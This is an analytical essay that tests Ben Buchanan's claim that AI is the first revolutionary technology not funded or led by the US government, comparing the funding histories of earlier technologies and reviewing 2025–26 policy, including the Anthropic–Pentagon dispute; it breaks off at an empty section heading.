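# Ben Buchanan's claim that AI is the first revolutionary technology not led by government

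## What Buchanan claims, and how his wording varies

Ben Buchanan is an American scholar of cyber operations who advised President Joe Biden on artificial intelligence. He argues that AI is the first revolutionary technology in about a century that the US government did not pay for in its early days. He says nuclear weapons, spaceflight, the internet and GPS all began with public, mostly military funding, whereas private companies have built and paid for modern AI. He concludes that the government by default understands AI less well than it understood those technologies and has less power to steer it.

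Buchanan has made the claim several times since early 2025, in words that differ enough to change what would count as a counterexample.

### Career and interests

In a 2026 podcast interview, Practical AI's *AI policy and the battle for computing power*, Buchanan recalled taking up AI between 2013 and 2015 to put off work on his doctorate, which was about how states hack one another's computer networks. AI researchers were then turning to machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by a person. By 2020 he had decided that computing power would determine who led the field. OpenAI researchers had just published their "scaling laws" paper, which showed that a model improves predictably as its developers use more computing power to train it.

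Buchanan joined the White House in 2021. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, he said he was one of a small group of officials who pressed for limits on the sale of advanced chips to China. The administration imposed those limits in 2022. He later became the first Special Adviser for AI. He left government in 2025 and now teaches at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies.

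Buchanan told Practical AI that much of his job as a White House adviser was explaining AI to senior officials. The need for someone to do this is some evidence for his view that the government had little knowledge of its own. But he told ChinaTalk that he had never worked in the Department of Defense or the intelligence agencies, so his account of how well they understood earlier technologies comes from reading history.

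Buchanan's financial interests have changed, or at least his disclosure of them has. In The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), a New York Times podcast episode of 4 March, Klein introduced him as someone whom the big AI labs were not paying. Buchanan and Collins (2025), in *The AI Grand Bargain*, an essay for the November/December issue of Foreign Affairs, disclosed that Buchanan advises AI and cybersecurity companies, including Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. (Tantum Collins was Director for Technology and National Security on Biden's National Security Council.) The essay proposes that the government help AI companies with electricity, foreign talent and security, and that the companies help the government understand and use AI. Firms that Buchanan advises would gain from this, which is a good reason to read the recommendations warily. It is a weaker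 reason to doubt his historical claim, because the White House was reasoning in much the same way while he still worked there.

### The claim and its later versions

Buchanan told Klein that AI is "the first revolutionary technology that is not funded by the Department of Defense", and added "basically". His earlier examples, from the last hundred years or so, were nuclear weapons, space, the early internet, the early microprocessor, the early days of large-scale aviation, radar and GPS. He said all of these fundamentally came from Defense Department money. He conceded that private firms did the inventing, but said the government's central role gave it an understanding of the technology and a capacity to shape where it went, and that "by default" it has neither in AI.

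He made the point again in the Foreign Affairs essay and in the interviews with ChinaTalk and Practical AI. The versions compare as follows.

| Date | Where | What sets AI apart | Period | What he grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The Ezra Klein Show | The Department of Defense did not fund it | About a hundred years | Private firms invented the earlier technologies |
| Nov./Dec. 2025 | Buchanan and Collins | Private firms did essentially all of the scaling up | None given | AI has roots in publicly funded science and still benefits from it |
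| Late 2025 | ChinaTalk | It comes almost exclusively from the private sector | Since the railroad | Private firms may have done the work on the earlier technologies |
| March 2026 | Practical AI | It comes from the private sector | About a hundred years | The US government paid for AI from the 1960s to the 1980s |

Railways spread in the nineteenth century, so "since the railroad" covers electric power, the telephone and the motor car. A limit of a hundred years excludes at least their early days. Anyone who thinks private money built one of those three can therefore reject the ChinaTalk version and still accept the other. Buchanan put "probably" in front of both.

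Buchanan's account of who paid also varies. He named the Department of Defense to Klein, but wrote with Collins of technologies that emerged from "U.S. government efforts" or on the back of significant public funding. The broader wording is easier to defend, if only because NASA, a civilian agency, ran the Moon programme.

The claim also shifts, less visibly, from who paid for the technology to who invented it. "Comes from the private sector" can mean either, and a summary posted with a transcript of the Practical AI interview describes AI as the first such technology "invented" privately. Buchanan cannot mean that, because he told Klein that private firms invented the earlier technologies, so private invention would not set AI apart. But his own wording makes the mistake easy. In the same interview he spoke of the government "not inventing" AI, and he and Collins used nearly the same words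 in Foreign Affairs.

Buchanan's account changed most on AI's own history. He did not mention public funding for AI to Klein. A year later he told Practical AI that the US government had been "footing the bill for everything" in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s but had largely stopped by the 1990s, leaving an "AI winter" in which little happened. He said companies such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic drove the field forward with machine learning from about 2012. This account is fairer, but it makes his comparison uneven. He judges nuclear weapons and radar by their early days, and the state paid for AI's early days too. AI differs from them only if machine learning since 2012 counts as a new technology.

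Buchanan and Collins also offered a reason for the difference. Nuclear weapons and spaceflight had no immediate commercial use, so only governments would pay for them. AI found paying customers quickly, and investors now fund projects on a scale that once required a state. AI also runs on cloud computing, in which companies rent out large banks of computers, and private companies had already mastered that business. The explanation fits nuclear weapons better than personal computing, which is on the essay's list of earlier technologies but found buyers early.

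In *The Bitter Struggle* (2026), Buchanan and Collins turned to what democracies should do with AI. Penguin Random House, which scheduled the book for 10 November, describes it as a case for democratic "preeminence" in AI and a warning that democracies are failing to deploy what they have invented. The publisher's summary includes nothing about who paid for AI. GZERO Media's *Why Washington can't slow down AI* (2026), a clip from an interview the following week, is not advertised as being about that subject either. In it, Buchanan explained why stronger regulation is urgent and why the race with China makes it harder to slow down.

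### The same reasoning in the White House

Jake Sullivan, Biden's National Security Adviser, had set out a version of the idea on 24 October 2024, about four months before the Klein interview. In a speech at the National Defense University in Washington, he announced a National Security Memorandum on AI (the 2024 memorandum), in which Biden told defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI and to help protect the companies that develop it. Sullivan named three things that distinguish AI from earlier technological leaps: the speed of its development, the uncertainty about how far it will go, and the fact that private companies, not the government, are leading it.

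Sullivan said that many of the leaps of the previous 80 years had come out of public research, funding and procurement. He acknowledged that the Department of Defense and other agencies had funded a large share of AI work in the twentieth century, but said the private sector had "propelled much of the last decade of progress".

Buchanan worked on the memorandum, so Sullivan's speech is not independent confirmation of his view, but it does show a more careful version of it. Sullivan said "many" leaps and never described AI as a first. He included electrification in his list of leaps the country had been through, but not in his list of those the government had shaped early on. He was also calmer about the consequences. He said that American companies had given the country a lead, that taxpayers did not have to cover the cost of training AI models, and that the government was "fully capable"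 of handling the tension between supporting the companies and guarding against harm.

### Four things that "led by government" can mean

A government can lead a technology in four ways, and both men slide between them.

- **Inventing:** the government's own scientists and engineers have the idea and build the first working version.
- **Funding:** the government pays for the work, whoever does it. Early funding is money that arrives before the technology has a commercial market, either as research grants or as purchases.
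- **Buying:** through procurement the government becomes a customer, and its orders can create a market for something it did not invent.
- **Directing:** the government decides what gets built, who may have it and how they may use it. This is state control.

A government can fund and buy a technology with a single purchase if it orders the product before anyone else wants it. Otherwise, it can easily play one role without the others. Buchanan and Collins use the example of the B-24 bombers that the Roosevelt administration had Ford build, where the government was the customer and a car company was the manufacturer. With the chip controls that Buchanan helped to bring about, the government directed the technology, though it had not invented the chips and was not their main customer.

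Buchanan's concession to Klein takes inventing out of the argument. What remains runs from funding to directing, with understanding in between:

1. The US government paid for the revolutionary technologies of the past century in their early days.
2. Paying for them gave it an understanding of them and the power to steer them.
3. It did not pay for modern AI.
4. So, by default, it lacks both the understanding and the power to steer in the case of AI.

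Steps 1 and 3 are matters of record. AI is the "first" only if step 1 holds without exception, but the conclusion doesn't depend on that. If one revolutionary technology of the 1950s had been privately funded, AI would be the second, and officials would still know just as much about AI as they do now.

Step 2 is a causal claim, and most of the argument depends on it. Buchanan gave it one sentence on The Ezra Klein Show, and Klein moved on to China without questioning it. Even if it is true, step 4 does not follow directly, because a government can also gain understanding by hiring experts, testing models or passing laws. The words "by default" answer this objection, since a funder picks up knowledge and influence in the ordinary course of paying, while a government that pays for nothing has to seek them out. Read this way, the conclusion allows that a government could understand AI very well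 by making the effort.

The claim also depends heavily on what "revolutionary" means, which Buchanan does not define. If it means any technology that greatly changes the economy, many private products qualify and step 1 is doubtful. If it means a technology that changes warfare, step 1 is nearly true by definition, since armed forces pay for weapons. A fair test would count only technologies that change both the economy and the balance of power between states.

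"AI" in steps 3 and 4 mainly means frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. A trained model consists of numbers called model weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, while others keep the weights secret and sell access. A government can place conditions on a company that keeps its weights private, but nobody can recall weights that are already on thousands of computers.

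In the ChinaTalk interview, Buchanan divides the contest with China into three parts: making the best models, diffusion and adoption. Diffusion is the spread of the technology to other firms, countries and users. Adoption is when an organisation, here mainly the military and the intelligence agencies, puts the technology to work. He thinks the United States could win on making the best models and still fall behind on adoption.

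### Whether the contrast is an analogy

Buchanan told Practical AI that he avoids analogies in almost every context when he explains AI. He cited a line about resisting metaphor in order to endure the thing itself, which he attributed, with some hesitation, to the essayist Susan Sontag. He said people should face AI directly rather than through older technologies such as nuclear power or the internet, even if officials find those familiar. He admitted that he does not always keep to this, having called an earlier book on AI *The New Fire*. He also used analogies elsewhere. Right after making his claim to Klein, he applied President Kennedy's 1962 case for American preeminence in space to AI. With ChinaTalk, he asked who would be AI's Hyman Rickover, the admiral who brought nuclear power into the US Navy, and he compared AI to the tank.

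Steps 1 and 3 of the claim about funding contrast AI with nuclear weapons and the internet, but step 4 depends on an analogy with earlier technologies. It says that the government lacks something in AI because it did not pay for it, which assumes that funding AI would have led the government to understand and steer it as it did technologies such as reactors and satellites. That assumption could be wrong. AI researchers themselves cannot fully explain how their models produce their answers, and a government that had paid for every chip might not have been able to either.

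## Whether the state paid for the earlier technologies, and for AI

Buchanan gave Klein seven examples of technologies that came from Defense Department money. Governments paid for the early work on most of them, but the US government was not always the first, and it paid for very little of the early work on the microprocessor. In the table, ARPA is the Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Defense Department's research arm, which later became DARPA.

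| Technology | Inventors | Early funding | First buyer | Who directed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | American, British and émigré European physicists | US Army, 1942–46, about $2 billion | US Army | War Department, then Atomic Energy Commission |
| Spaceflight | German, Soviet and American rocket engineers | German army from the 1930s; Soviet and US governments (Apollo: about $25 billion) | Armed forces, NASA | Governments |
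| Internet | Researchers in the US and Europe, 1960s–70s | ARPA, whose first network opened in 1969 | Defense Department, universities | ARPA, then National Science Foundation |
| GPS | Air Force and Navy engineers and their contractors | Department of Defense, from 1973 | US armed forces | Department of Defense |
| Radar | Separate teams in several countries, 1930s | Mostly each country's armed forces | Armed forces | Armed forces |
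| Large-scale aviation | Wright brothers (1903), then many firms | The Wrights' own money, later military orders and airmail contracts | US Army, 1909 | Manufacturers in peacetime, government in wartime |
| Microprocessor | Intel and rival chip firms, 1969–71 | Mostly private customers | Makers of calculators and terminals | Chip firms |

Buchanan is literally wrong to credit the Department of Defense, but the error matters little. The department dates from the late 1940s, so it cannot have paid for the atomic bomb or early radar. The Army ran the Manhattan Project under the old War Department. NASA has been a civilian agency since Congress created it in 1958. "Federal government" would be accurate in all three cases, and is probably what he meant by "basically".

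Spaceflight and radar are still a problem for the broader wording, because other governments paid for them first. The German army funded the V-2, the first rocket to reach space, and the Soviet government funded the first satellite. British researchers working for the Admiralty invented the cavity magnetron, a compact, powerful source of radar waves, which Britain gave to the Americans in 1940. The US government then spent so heavily on both technologies that they still belong on Buchanan's list. But the US started partly from knowledge that other states had paid for, and after the war it brought many of the V-2's engineers to America. A government can evidently catch up on a technology it did not fund at the start, if it pays for the next stage.

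The Wright brothers paid for their airplane with money from their bicycle shop. The War Department had given the scientist Samuel Langley $50,000 to build a flying machine, but it fell into the Potomac nine days before the Wrights' first powered flight. Buchanan avoids this counterexample by saying "large-scale aviation". Airmail contracts kept many American airlines in business in the 1920s and 1930s, and the government ordered hundreds of thousands of military aircraft during the Second World War.

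### The microprocessor

The microprocessor, the chip that does a computer's central calculating and control work, is the hardest item on the list to defend. Laws (2018), in *Who Invented the Microprocessor?*, traces Intel's first one to Busicom, a Japanese calculator maker. Intel built the chip, the 4004, as the central chip in a set of four for Busicom's machines. According to the Computer History Museum, Intel saw that other customers might want the set, so it secured the right to sell it to them and launched it in 1971.

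Intel's next processor, the 8008, began with a 1970 contract from Computer Terminal Corporation, another private firm. That company never used the chip, but Intel developed it into the x86 family, which Laws calls the most successful in history. Some experts credit Lee Boysel with the first microprocessor. His start-up demonstrated working chips for commercial computer terminals in April 1969. None of these projects had a military customer.

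One early processor design did come from military work. In 1968 two engineers, Steve Geller and Ray Holt, began work on a flight computer for the US Navy's F-14 fighter, under contract from the aircraft's manufacturer. A complete set of the processor's six chips existed in 1970, before Intel's 4004. Holt argues that it was the first microprocessor, but the usual definition requires most or all of the processor to fit on one chip. A bigger problem for Buchanan is that security concerns kept Holt's paper on the design unpublished from 1971 to 1998, so commercial engineers can have learned little from it.

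Buchanan has a better case one step further back, with the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on a single piece of semiconductor. Private firms invented this too. Jack Kilby built one at Texas Instruments in 1958, and Robert Noyce worked out how to manufacture them at Fairchild Semiconductor, a company that had started with venture capital. But almost nobody could afford the early chips except the government. History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit* reproduces the economist Richard Nelson's figures for American shipments:

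| Year | Total shipments | Bought by the federal government | Federal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% |
| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | 85% |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | 53% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% |

Most of the early chip purchases were for the guidance computers of the Apollo spacecraft and the Air Force's Minuteman II nuclear missile. *1962*, an entry in the Computer History Museum's history of semiconductors, puts Apollo's early consumption at 200,000 chips for $20 to $30 each, or $4 million to $6 million in all. These orders lowered manufacturing costs and settled doubts about the chips' reliability.

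FedTech's *How government helped spur microchip industry* (2018) repeats a claim that NASA was buying 60% of the country's integrated circuits by the mid-1960s. That cannot be right for 1965, because the museum says Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest single consumer by then, so Apollo's share must have been below half. It may be right for an earlier year.

The government gained this position by buying chips, and it paid for relatively little of the research. Noyce, in *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, estimated that an initial $2 million of government money had led to about $100 million of research and development. Companies paid for most of that because there was a military market for the chips. Noyce and his colleague Gordon Moore learned their trade in a business that government orders had built. They left Fairchild in 1968 to found Intel, which sold the first commercial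 microprocessor.

The microprocessor's history is a problem for Buchanan's claim because AI's is similar. In both cases, public money supported the groundwork, and private firms then built the product for private customers. If funding the groundwork is enough to make the microprocessor a government-funded technology, AI is one too. If it is not, the private sector produced the microprocessor some forty years before modern AI, and AI is not the first. Buchanan could reply that the government was once the chip industry's only customer but has never been machine learning's only customer. This may well have given officials more influence over chips, but it is a difference of degree, which is not enough to make AI the first.

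### Other private inventions of the same century

The transistor is a stronger counterexample, since it clearly changed both the economy and the balance of power. Three physicists invented it in 1947 at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. Wartime government radar programmes had paid for research on the semiconductors that the inventors used, and AT&T could afford long-term research because it was a regulated monopoly. The armed forces soon became important customers, but AT&T chose the project and paid for it before they had signed any contract for transistors.

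The contraceptive pill is a weaker counterexample. Katharine McCormick, a wealthy campaigner for women's rights, paid for most of the research in the 1950s, and American regulators approved the pill in 1960. It transformed women's education and careers but had no obvious effect on the balance of power between states. It counts against Buchanan's claim only if "revolutionary" covers any technology that greatly changes the economy.

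Several scholars have argued more carefully than Buchanan that the government funded major technologies. The economist Vernon Ruttan argued in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006) that military research and procurement were a major source of America's most widely used technologies, including aircraft, computers and the internet. Mariana Mazzucato, in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), traced the main technologies inside the iPhone to public funding. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) found that the federal government paid for most of the country's early digital computers.

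Deirdre McCloskey and Alberto Mingardi replied to Mazzucato in *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020) that paying for an ingredient is not the same as creating the product, and that her approach gives entrepreneurs and customers too little credit. Buchanan can accept most of that, since he already grants that private firms did the inventing. His argument depends on the government having been deeply involved, and Ruttan's evidence about procurement supports that better than Mazzucato's about the iPhone. A government has to learn how a bomber works to specify and buy one, but it could give a university a grant for touchscreen research twenty years before the iPhone without knowing anything about phones.

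### The railroad

In the ChinaTalk version of the claim, the railroad is the last revolutionary technology before AI to come from the private sector. The railroad is an odd choice, because the federal government heavily subsidised the most famous American railways. The Pacific Railway Act of 1862 gave the companies building the first transcontinental line 6,400 acres of public land for each mile of track, and Congress doubled the grant two years later. The government also lent them between $16,000 and $48,000 a mile in bonds, depending on the terrain, or about $65 million in total. Across the country, federal land grants to railways totalled roughly 130 million acres. The land cost the Treasury little, partly because it did not rightfully belong to the government, as the blog Earthbound Report (2026) points out.

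The government also had a strategic motive. The historian Richard White told the journalist Derek Thompson that it first financed the transcontinental railways to keep California in the Union during the Civil War. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* notes that the government got special low rates for its freight and passengers in return for the subsidy, while farmers in towns with a single line paid whatever the railway could charge. The low rates are decent evidence for step 2 of Buchanan's argument, that paying for a technology brings some power over it, although railways are the technology he treats as the exception.

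Buchanan can still defend the railroad example by insisting on the *early* days and on *federal* money. American railways began to open around 1830, and Congress made its first large land grant to one in 1850. Private investors, states and cities paid for most of the track built in between, so the railroad did start without much federal funding. But federal support still gave the government influence when it arrived about twenty years later, which suggests that a state doesn't have to fund a technology from the start to gain influence over it.

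### Public money behind AI

AI also started with a little private money. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched the field, and companies such as IBM paid for their own researchers to attend. The National Research Council concluded that the idea of AI came from the private sector but that the field's growth depended largely on public investment.

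The military began funding AI almost immediately. The Air Force paid for nearly all the work on the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved theorems in logic and that many people consider the first successful AI program. When John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started their AI project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1957, a military-funded laboratory gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. ARPA opened a computing office in 1962 and turned these small efforts into a discipline, with major centres at MIT, Carnegie Tech and Stanford. At first it gave researchers great freedom. One MIT programme spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI with few specific objectives. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) calls the Defense Department "arguably the first major investor" in the field, which is fair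 if the Rockefeller Foundation's $7,500 grant for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop is too small to count as major.

The largest early effort was DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, which began in 1983 with a plan to spend $1 billion over ten years. DARPA wanted an autonomous vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle management system for the Navy. It expected these projects to drive progress in vision, speech, language and expert systems. (An expert system applies rules that programmers have drawn from human specialists.) Federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, and DARPA supplied about two thirds of the 1988 total.

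The programme had mixed results. Contractors struggled to meet its milestones, and the market for the specialised computers that ran much AI software collapsed when cheaper general-purpose workstations improved. According to "Computer technology", a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, what remained of the programme disappeared into a larger one for supercomputers after about 1990. The reviewer still thought it misleading to call the programme a failure. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, found that even the programme's veterans disagreed about its goals and achievements. Their disagreement suggests that funding a technology does not guarantee that a government understands it.

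Buchanan overstated the decline in government funding when he told Practical AI that the state had largely stopped paying for AI by the 1990s. According to the National Research Council, DARPA remained the main American funder of AI research through the 1990s, and one of its applied programmes for intelligent systems and software received about $60 million in 1995. Funding for open-ended work did shrink. The DARPA budget that covered basic AI research and other computer science fell from $35 million to $22 million between 1991 and 1996.

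Most of the expert systems of the 1980s have little to do with today's models, which are neural networks, layers of simple calculating units that learn from examples. But public money supported neural network research too. Pyati's *How Universities Shaped Artificial Intelligence to Support National Defense* credits the Defense Department, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation with sustained support for Geoffrey Hinton, David Rumelhart and James McClelland. In 1986, Hinton and Rumelhart helped to popularise backpropagation, the method developers still use to train neural networks. Pyati was writing for an association of research universities, which has good reason to stress what grants achieve, but the support itself is not in doubt.

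Hinton moved to the University of Toronto in 1987, partly because he disliked relying on American military funding. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which gets much of its money from governments, started a neural networks programme under him when few other funders were interested. Hinton and two of his students then built AlexNet, the image-recognition system whose victory in a 2012 contest set off the current boom. They trained it on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that American university researchers had assembled with help from the National Science Foundation and gifts from technology companies.

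The event that begins Buchanan's private era took place at a public university in Canada. Google bought the three researchers' small company the following year, and the work soon moved into industry. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, notes that machine learning models of the kind behind ChatGPT began in publicly funded universities, but that by 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models tracked by Stanford's AI Index.

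### Who pays for AI now

Private spending on AI is now far larger than public spending. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, compares about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research and development in fiscal 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024, a ratio of about 33 to one. His federal figure excludes military spending, which matters in an argument about the Department of Defense. Widder and colleagues report that the department requested $1.8 billion for AI research, development and testing in fiscal 2024. Adding that request lowers the ratio to roughly 21 to one.

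These sums are not strictly comparable, because they come from different years and much of the private money goes to companies that use AI rather than to developers of frontier models. But figures for private investment also usually leave out the large sums that firms such as Google and Meta spend from their own revenue. Buchanan and Collins put the leading AI companies' spending on infrastructure in late 2025 at hundreds of billions of dollars. Segal also quotes OpenAI researchers who wrote in February 2026 that private spending on advanced AI plausibly exceeds the military research budgets of "nearly every country in the world". OpenAI has an interest in looking that important, but the statement is believable given these figures.

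The government still funds AI, though. The $274 million it spent in 1988 would be about $700 million at today's prices, and its non-defence AI research budget alone is now more than four times that, although officials may use the label "AI" more broadly than they did then. It also supports the industry indirectly. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories, although Buchanan described it to ChinaTalk as a supply-chain policy that makes sense whether or not AI becomes very powerful. Federal spending on AI has grown, but its share of the total has fallen, as happened with integrated circuits between 1962 and 1968.

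The government is also a small customer for AI. In June 2025 the Defense Department awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and in July it awarded Anthropic, Google and xAI each a contract with the same ceiling. Even the full $800 million would be under 1% of the private investment in Segal's comparison. By contrast, the government bought every integrated circuit in 1962 and could tell the manufacturers what it needed.

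The state has funded AI, and Buchanan no longer claims otherwise. Private companies did pay to scale AI up, but AI is not the first revolutionary technology for which that is true. Private firms also paid for most of the growth of personal computing, and telephone and cable companies laid most of the internet's network after the government handed it over in 1995. Only nuclear weapons, spaceflight before the 2000s, GPS and wartime technologies such as radar clearly differ from AI in who paid to scale them up. AI is unusual in its timing. Governments paid for the internet's basic design and bought the first chips before either had much of a market, whereas frontier models became important to national security while private companies were paying for nearly all of their development.

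## What private leadership does to the state's knowledge and control

Buchanan has never explained in detail how funding a technology gives a government understanding and power. The most likely explanation is that a funder has to employ experts who can judge the work, sees results before the public does, and can write conditions into its contracts.

The state's control depends most on its contracts. Under long-standing American defence procurement rules, the government can use software more or less as it likes if it paid for all the development. If a company paid for the development and sells the software commercially, the government normally accepts the company's standard licence.

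Nuclear weapons fit this explanation well. The Army paid the physicists, owned the factories and chose what to build. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and the government kept ownership. But lasting control also required a law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave a new federal commission ownership of the country's fissile material and of nearly every plant that could make it. Congress could have passed the same law about a privately invented bomb, although the government would then have had to buy or seize the plants.

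The internet is a poor example of government leadership bringing lasting control. Until the early 1990s, the National Science Foundation kept most commercial traffic off the network it paid for, but it lost that power when commercial networks took over. In 1996 Congress passed a law to keep indecent material away from children online, and the Supreme Court struck down its main provisions a year later. The Commerce Department supervised the domain name system until 2016, but this gave it no say over what companies built on the network. The Defense Department also paid for GPS, and it still controls GPS because it runs the satellites. Until 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. Government funding seems to bring lasting control only when the government keeps what it paid for.

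### What the Biden White House could do

The Biden administration tried to obtain through regulation some of the knowledge that the government would have had as a funder. Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, their protection of model weights, and their safety test results. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president prioritize government orders and collect information from industry. The order used only the power to collect information, so officials could not use it to stop a release, even if a test result worried them.

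Buchanan told The Ezra Klein Show that the order requiring AI companies to share test results with the government was the closest the Biden White House came to regulation. The companies had already promised to do the tests. He said that the order applied only to the top few labs, which had no warning and were not all pleased, and that some chief executives estimated it would take one employee a day to comply. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, so the requirement lasted less than fifteen months.

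The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute, which tested models for national security risks by agreement with their developers. The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Buchanan and Collins, it worked with the Department of Energy and Anthropic to check whether models had dangerous knowledge about nuclear weapons, and some companies have let it examine models before release. A government can evidently see new models early without paying to develop them, at least while the companies are willing. It has had more trouble keeping experts, as Buchanan and Collins write that the Biden administration hired hundreds of AI specialists, many of whom have since left or lost their jobs.

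Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and Trump adviser, accused the Biden White House of wanting far more control than this. In a recording that Klein played to Buchanan, Andreessen described meeting senior officials in May 2024. By his account, they told him that in a second term they would limit AI to two or three large companies, control those companies directly and keep start-ups out.

Buchanan said he had met Andreessen once and that Andreessen had raised concerns about start-ups and competition. He did not say whether anyone had used those words. Instead he pointed to the 2023 order's long section on competition and the administration's guidance that agencies buy from many vendors. Officials had also studied open-weight models and concluded in 2024 that there was not yet enough evidence to restrict them. He added that the economics of computing power favour big companies anyway.

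This is good evidence about Biden's first term, but Andreessen was describing plans for a second. He also invests in the kind of start-up those plans would have hurt. If his account is accurate, some officials thought they could control a technology the government had not paid for, which is the opposite of Buchanan's worry.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over who decides how the military may use a privately built model. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in her August *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

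Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year contract. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and kills its targets without human involvement. These limits were only written terms, because Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude and cannot alter or shut down a model already on military systems.

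In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

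Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. He then formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

The government's main argument is that a supplier should have no veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the company might disable or alter Claude during a war. He later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to phone them in real time to ask for exceptions.

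Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. Dean Ball, who drafted much of Trump's AI Action Plan while in the White House and later joined a court brief supporting Anthropic, explained the surveillance argument in an interview with the economist Russ Roberts (2026). The government can legally buy commercial data such as the locations of people's phones. It has never had enough analysts to examine everyone's data, but AI could do the analysis. Ball was willing to accept that the Pentagon could insist on all lawful uses. He objected to the punishment, which he described as an attempt to destroy a company for refusing the government's terms. Roberts presented the opposing argument that the Pentagon is responsible for keeping Americans safe, so a private company should not dictate what it may do.

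The courts have split. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She struck down one designation, along with the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but said the Pentagon was free to choose another AI supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down during an important operation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of the three judges had already questioned at the May hearing whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all.

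On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, Vincent (2026) reported for the news site DefenseScoop.

*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because the court has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

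The Pentagon has been adding and switching AI suppliers without waiting for the courts. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 31 August that models from xAI and OpenAI had joined Google's on the department's internal AI service. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the department was about to finish moving its classified work from Anthropic to other suppliers.

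The dispute partly supports Buchanan. The Pentagon wanted Claude without restrictions and could not get it, because Anthropic had built Claude with private money and could afford to lose a $200 million contract. If the government had paid for Claude's development, it could probably have used the model as it pleased. But the government found replacements in about seven months and did great damage to Anthropic, which estimates its lost business in the billions of dollars. The government therefore has plenty of power over AI companies, even if it cannot make a particular company supply a particular product.

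The replacements may not give the Pentagon all the control it wanted. Ball told Roberts that OpenAI's agreement relied on technical safeguards instead of Anthropic's contractual limits, which could let a model refuse a request for mass surveillance. If the safeguards work as Ball described, OpenAI will have more practical control over military use than Anthropic had.

The record also casts doubt on how well officials understand AI. Michael's four-page memorandum, the government's whole written case for the designation, relied heavily on the claim that Anthropic could access models it had already delivered. Government lawyers later backed away from this claim and accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model with opaque workings. Michael may have misunderstood the technology, as Buchanan would predict. Lin's explanation was that officials wanted to make an example of a critic.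 She noted that on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic about a new draft contract and said they were "very close".

### Control through law

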